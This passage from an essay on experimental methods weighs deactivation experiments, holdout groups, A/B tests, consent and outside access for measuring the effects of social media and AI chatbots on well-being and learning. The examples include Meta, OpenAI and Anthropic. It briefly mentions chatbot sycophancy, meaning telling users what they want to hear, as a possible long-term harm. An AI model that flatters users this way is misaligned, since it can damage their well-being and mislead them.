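A holdout shows the effect of one feature, but not of the whole product. To measure the whole product's effect, researchers have to compare people who keep using it with people who stop. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, which took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both services, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users through invitations in their feeds. A random 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone took a break and knew they were in a study.

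People who left Facebook scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Leaving Instagram improved scores by 0.041 SD, but this was no longer statistically significant once Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in a review they cite improved people's emotional state by 0.27 SD.

The Instagram experiment was one of the largest on this question, but its result was unclear because it had too few people to reliably detect an effect as small as the estimate. By the sample-size formula, a simple comparison of 15,585 people in groups this unequal has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05 SD, and the estimate was below that. The AI deactivation experiment had a similar design but about a twenty-fifth as many people. A developer could repeat it on the scale of Meta's study to settle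 whether the effect on loneliness is real.

Meta's data, which outsiders could not have collected, showed that participants who agreed to tracking spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps. The researchers also analyzed their data using standard methods that do not rely on random assignment, and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between heavy and light chatbot users, however large the sample.

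Meta had previously started a smaller study of this kind. In November 2025, filings in a lawsuit by American school districts disclosed Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who left for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The filings allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results, blamed the findings on negative media coverage of the company, and told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

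Meta denies this account. Its spokesman, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), said the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome participants' expectations, and that it failed. In his view, it showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

That objection is fair, and it also applies to the AI deactivation experiment. Allcott and colleagues gave their comparison group a one-week break partly to address this problem, and their result still pointed in the same direction as Project Mercury's. Even so, a weakness in a study is a reason to publish it with a warning or to run a better one. The documents are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was. One employee quoted in the filings worried that, if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about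 cigarettes.

### Trials of AI in use

The same methods can show that a product helps people. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through problems and checks their understanding. The comparison group used Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. This made the trial more informative than an ordinary A/B test, which would have compared one version of ChatGPT with another.

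Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, so they would have averaged 69 points if the comparison group had averaged 60. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include students who barely used study mode or had technical trouble. If the three groups in the trial (two had different variants of study mode) were equal in size, a simple comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 SD and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so the neuroscience result is weak evidence either way. OpenAI also published the analysis before it was finished.

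OpenAI acknowledges that an exam soon after studying doesn't show whether the gains last, or whether students have become less persistent or less creative. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford have developed measures that combine automated analysis of students' conversations with standard tests given before, during and after they use ChatGPT. They are trying these measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. If half the students were randomly assigned a different version of ChatGPT, the study could detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that no long-term results had appeared. OpenAI expects some of its questions to take years to answer, according to SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, and plans shorter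 studies alongside for earlier signals.

Anthropic has begun to measure well-being directly, though not yet in an experiment. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2, found that people's well-being was generally more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use. The questions covered satisfaction with life, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

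Matching surveys to usage records improves on studying logs alone. But people who use Claude deliberately may be more deliberate in general, and happier for that reason. Anthropic could test this by giving a random half of its users a feature that encourages deliberate use, then asking both halves the same questions. The experiment would need more people than the 624 in this study. Split into two equal groups, 624 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, which is more than twice the effect Zhao and colleagues found from giving up AI.

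### What live tests miss, and how to fix it

A short test mostly captures users' first impressions. Friendly chatbots lost more than half of their lead in engagement over four weeks, and many harms would take longer to appear. A holdout group can detect slower harms, but the company has to wait for the results. In the meantime, it can track a quick measure that it believes predicts the later harm. Anthropic already measures sycophancy, partly because telling people what they want to hear may damage their well-being in the long run. But the company is still assuming that less sycophancy makes people better off, and a long trial would have to confirm this before it could use sycophancy scores in place of long-term measurements of well-being.

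A test can miss harm if the harmed users quit. Suppose everyone on the old version rates their well-being at 7 out of 10. On the new version, 90% still say 7, but the other 10% drop to 3 and quit. The true average has fallen to 6.6, but a survey inside the app would still average 7. The company should survey a random sample of everyone it assigned at the start, by email if necessary, and pay them enough that they answer. It should also report how many people it lost from each group.

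Some effects reach people outside the test. If a chatbot takes up someone's evenings, a friend who has never used it may end up lonelier too. That friend might even be in the comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike. Researchers can avoid much of this by assigning whole schools or towns by chance, so that most people who affect each other get the same version. This takes more people, since students at one school resemble each other and each adds less new information. The number needed grows to:

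original number × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*]

Here *m* is the number of people in each school and *c* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 students per school and a share of 0.05, detecting 0.1 SD takes about 9,300 students (93 schools) in each group instead of 1,570. Even such a trial would miss changes that affect a whole market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their study measures what happens when one person stops seeing ads, but not what would happen to prices and products if everyone did.

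The hardest harms to find with an A/B test are those that both versions cause equally. If every version of a chatbot reduces users' conversations with friends by the same amount, comparing versions will not reveal the reduction, however many users take part. Detecting it requires a comparison group that does not use the chatbot.

| Limit of an A/B test | Design that deals with it | Main difficulty |
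|---|---|---|
| It ends too soon | Holdout group, started before launch | Results take months or years |
| Harmed users leave | Follow everyone assigned, including people who quit | Few answer surveys |
| Effects spread to other people | Assign whole schools or towns | Takes many more people |
| Both versions do the same harm | Deactivation experiment, or delayed access for some | People know which group they are in |
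| No measured outcome reflects the harm | Add surveys, skill tests or checks with known answers | Someone has to suspect the harm first |

A company also has to decide what result would count as clean. "No significant difference" may only mean that the test was small. A safer rule is to set the largest acceptable harm in advance and launch only if the margin of error rules out anything worse. If the limit for loneliness is an increase of 0.03 SD, a measured increase of 0.01 SD with a margin of 0.05 SD either way fails because the true increase could be as large as 0.06 SD, though many companies might be tempted to read it as a pass.

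### Consent

People in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one. The best-known dispute over this concerns an experiment that researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published in 2014. Facebook had shown almost 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week to see whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' emotions with no permission other than their agreement to its general terms. The journal that published the study added a note of concern about consent.

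One defense of such tests is that companies routinely change their products without asking users. OpenAI gave HH to everyone within two days. Giving it to 1% of users for a month and checking on them carefully would have exposed fewer people and might have prevented the full launch, so it would be odd to object more strongly to the test than to the launch.

This is convincing when the company believes the new version is at least as good as the old one. It is much weaker when staff already suspect harm and want to measure it, because the people in the test then bear a risk for the benefit of others, and some of them may be ill. Facebook's ad holdout avoids the problem by removing something few people would miss, and the same approach would work for many AI features. When researchers need to expose people to something that may harm them, they can ask first, as Velez and colleagues did when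 they warned participants about persuasive content. But volunteers differ from other users and may be on their guard. Those in OpenAI's early trials, for example, will probably be unusually keen on ChatGPT.

Developers' tests do not automatically receive outside ethical review. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that no review board examined their study, though survey participants did consent. For tests that involve distress or dependence, a review board could at least require rules for stopping early and a way to help participants who turn out to be in danger.

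### Publication and outside access

Only developers can run most of these tests, and they have reasons not to publish bad results. The study by Allcott and colleagues used one arrangement that reduces this problem. Meta's staff worked with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The results on emotional state still took more than four years after the experiment to come out, in April 2025. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press complained that papers from the same project were slow to appear and that Meta, whose press releases the academics did not control, habitually presented them as exonerating the company.

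AI companies have started to let outside researchers study their logs. In 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. The groups saw only summaries of the conversations, so they had little chance of spotting mistakes in how Claude had sorted them. They had to test their questions on the public WildChat collection instead, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. The samples included free users and individual subscribers but not business customers. Anthropic found the project slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it.

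The three groups had access only to passive observation and could not change what Claude did for anyone, follow users over time or ask them how they were. To study loneliness or skill, outsiders would need to propose a live test, agree with the developer on which outcomes to measure and have the right to publish whatever they found. Privacy is less of an obstacle to such a test than to research using logs, because comparing two groups requires only a few numbers about each person and no conversations.

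A public register would help with the tests that developers run alone. If companies had to list each long-term study of harm before starting it, including the outcomes to be measured and the planned number of participants, outsiders could ask about studies whose results were never published. Medical researchers already do this for drug trials. Brynjolfsson and colleagues registered their 2022 survey, but Facebook had not registered the holdout group it drew on, which had been running for nine years by then.
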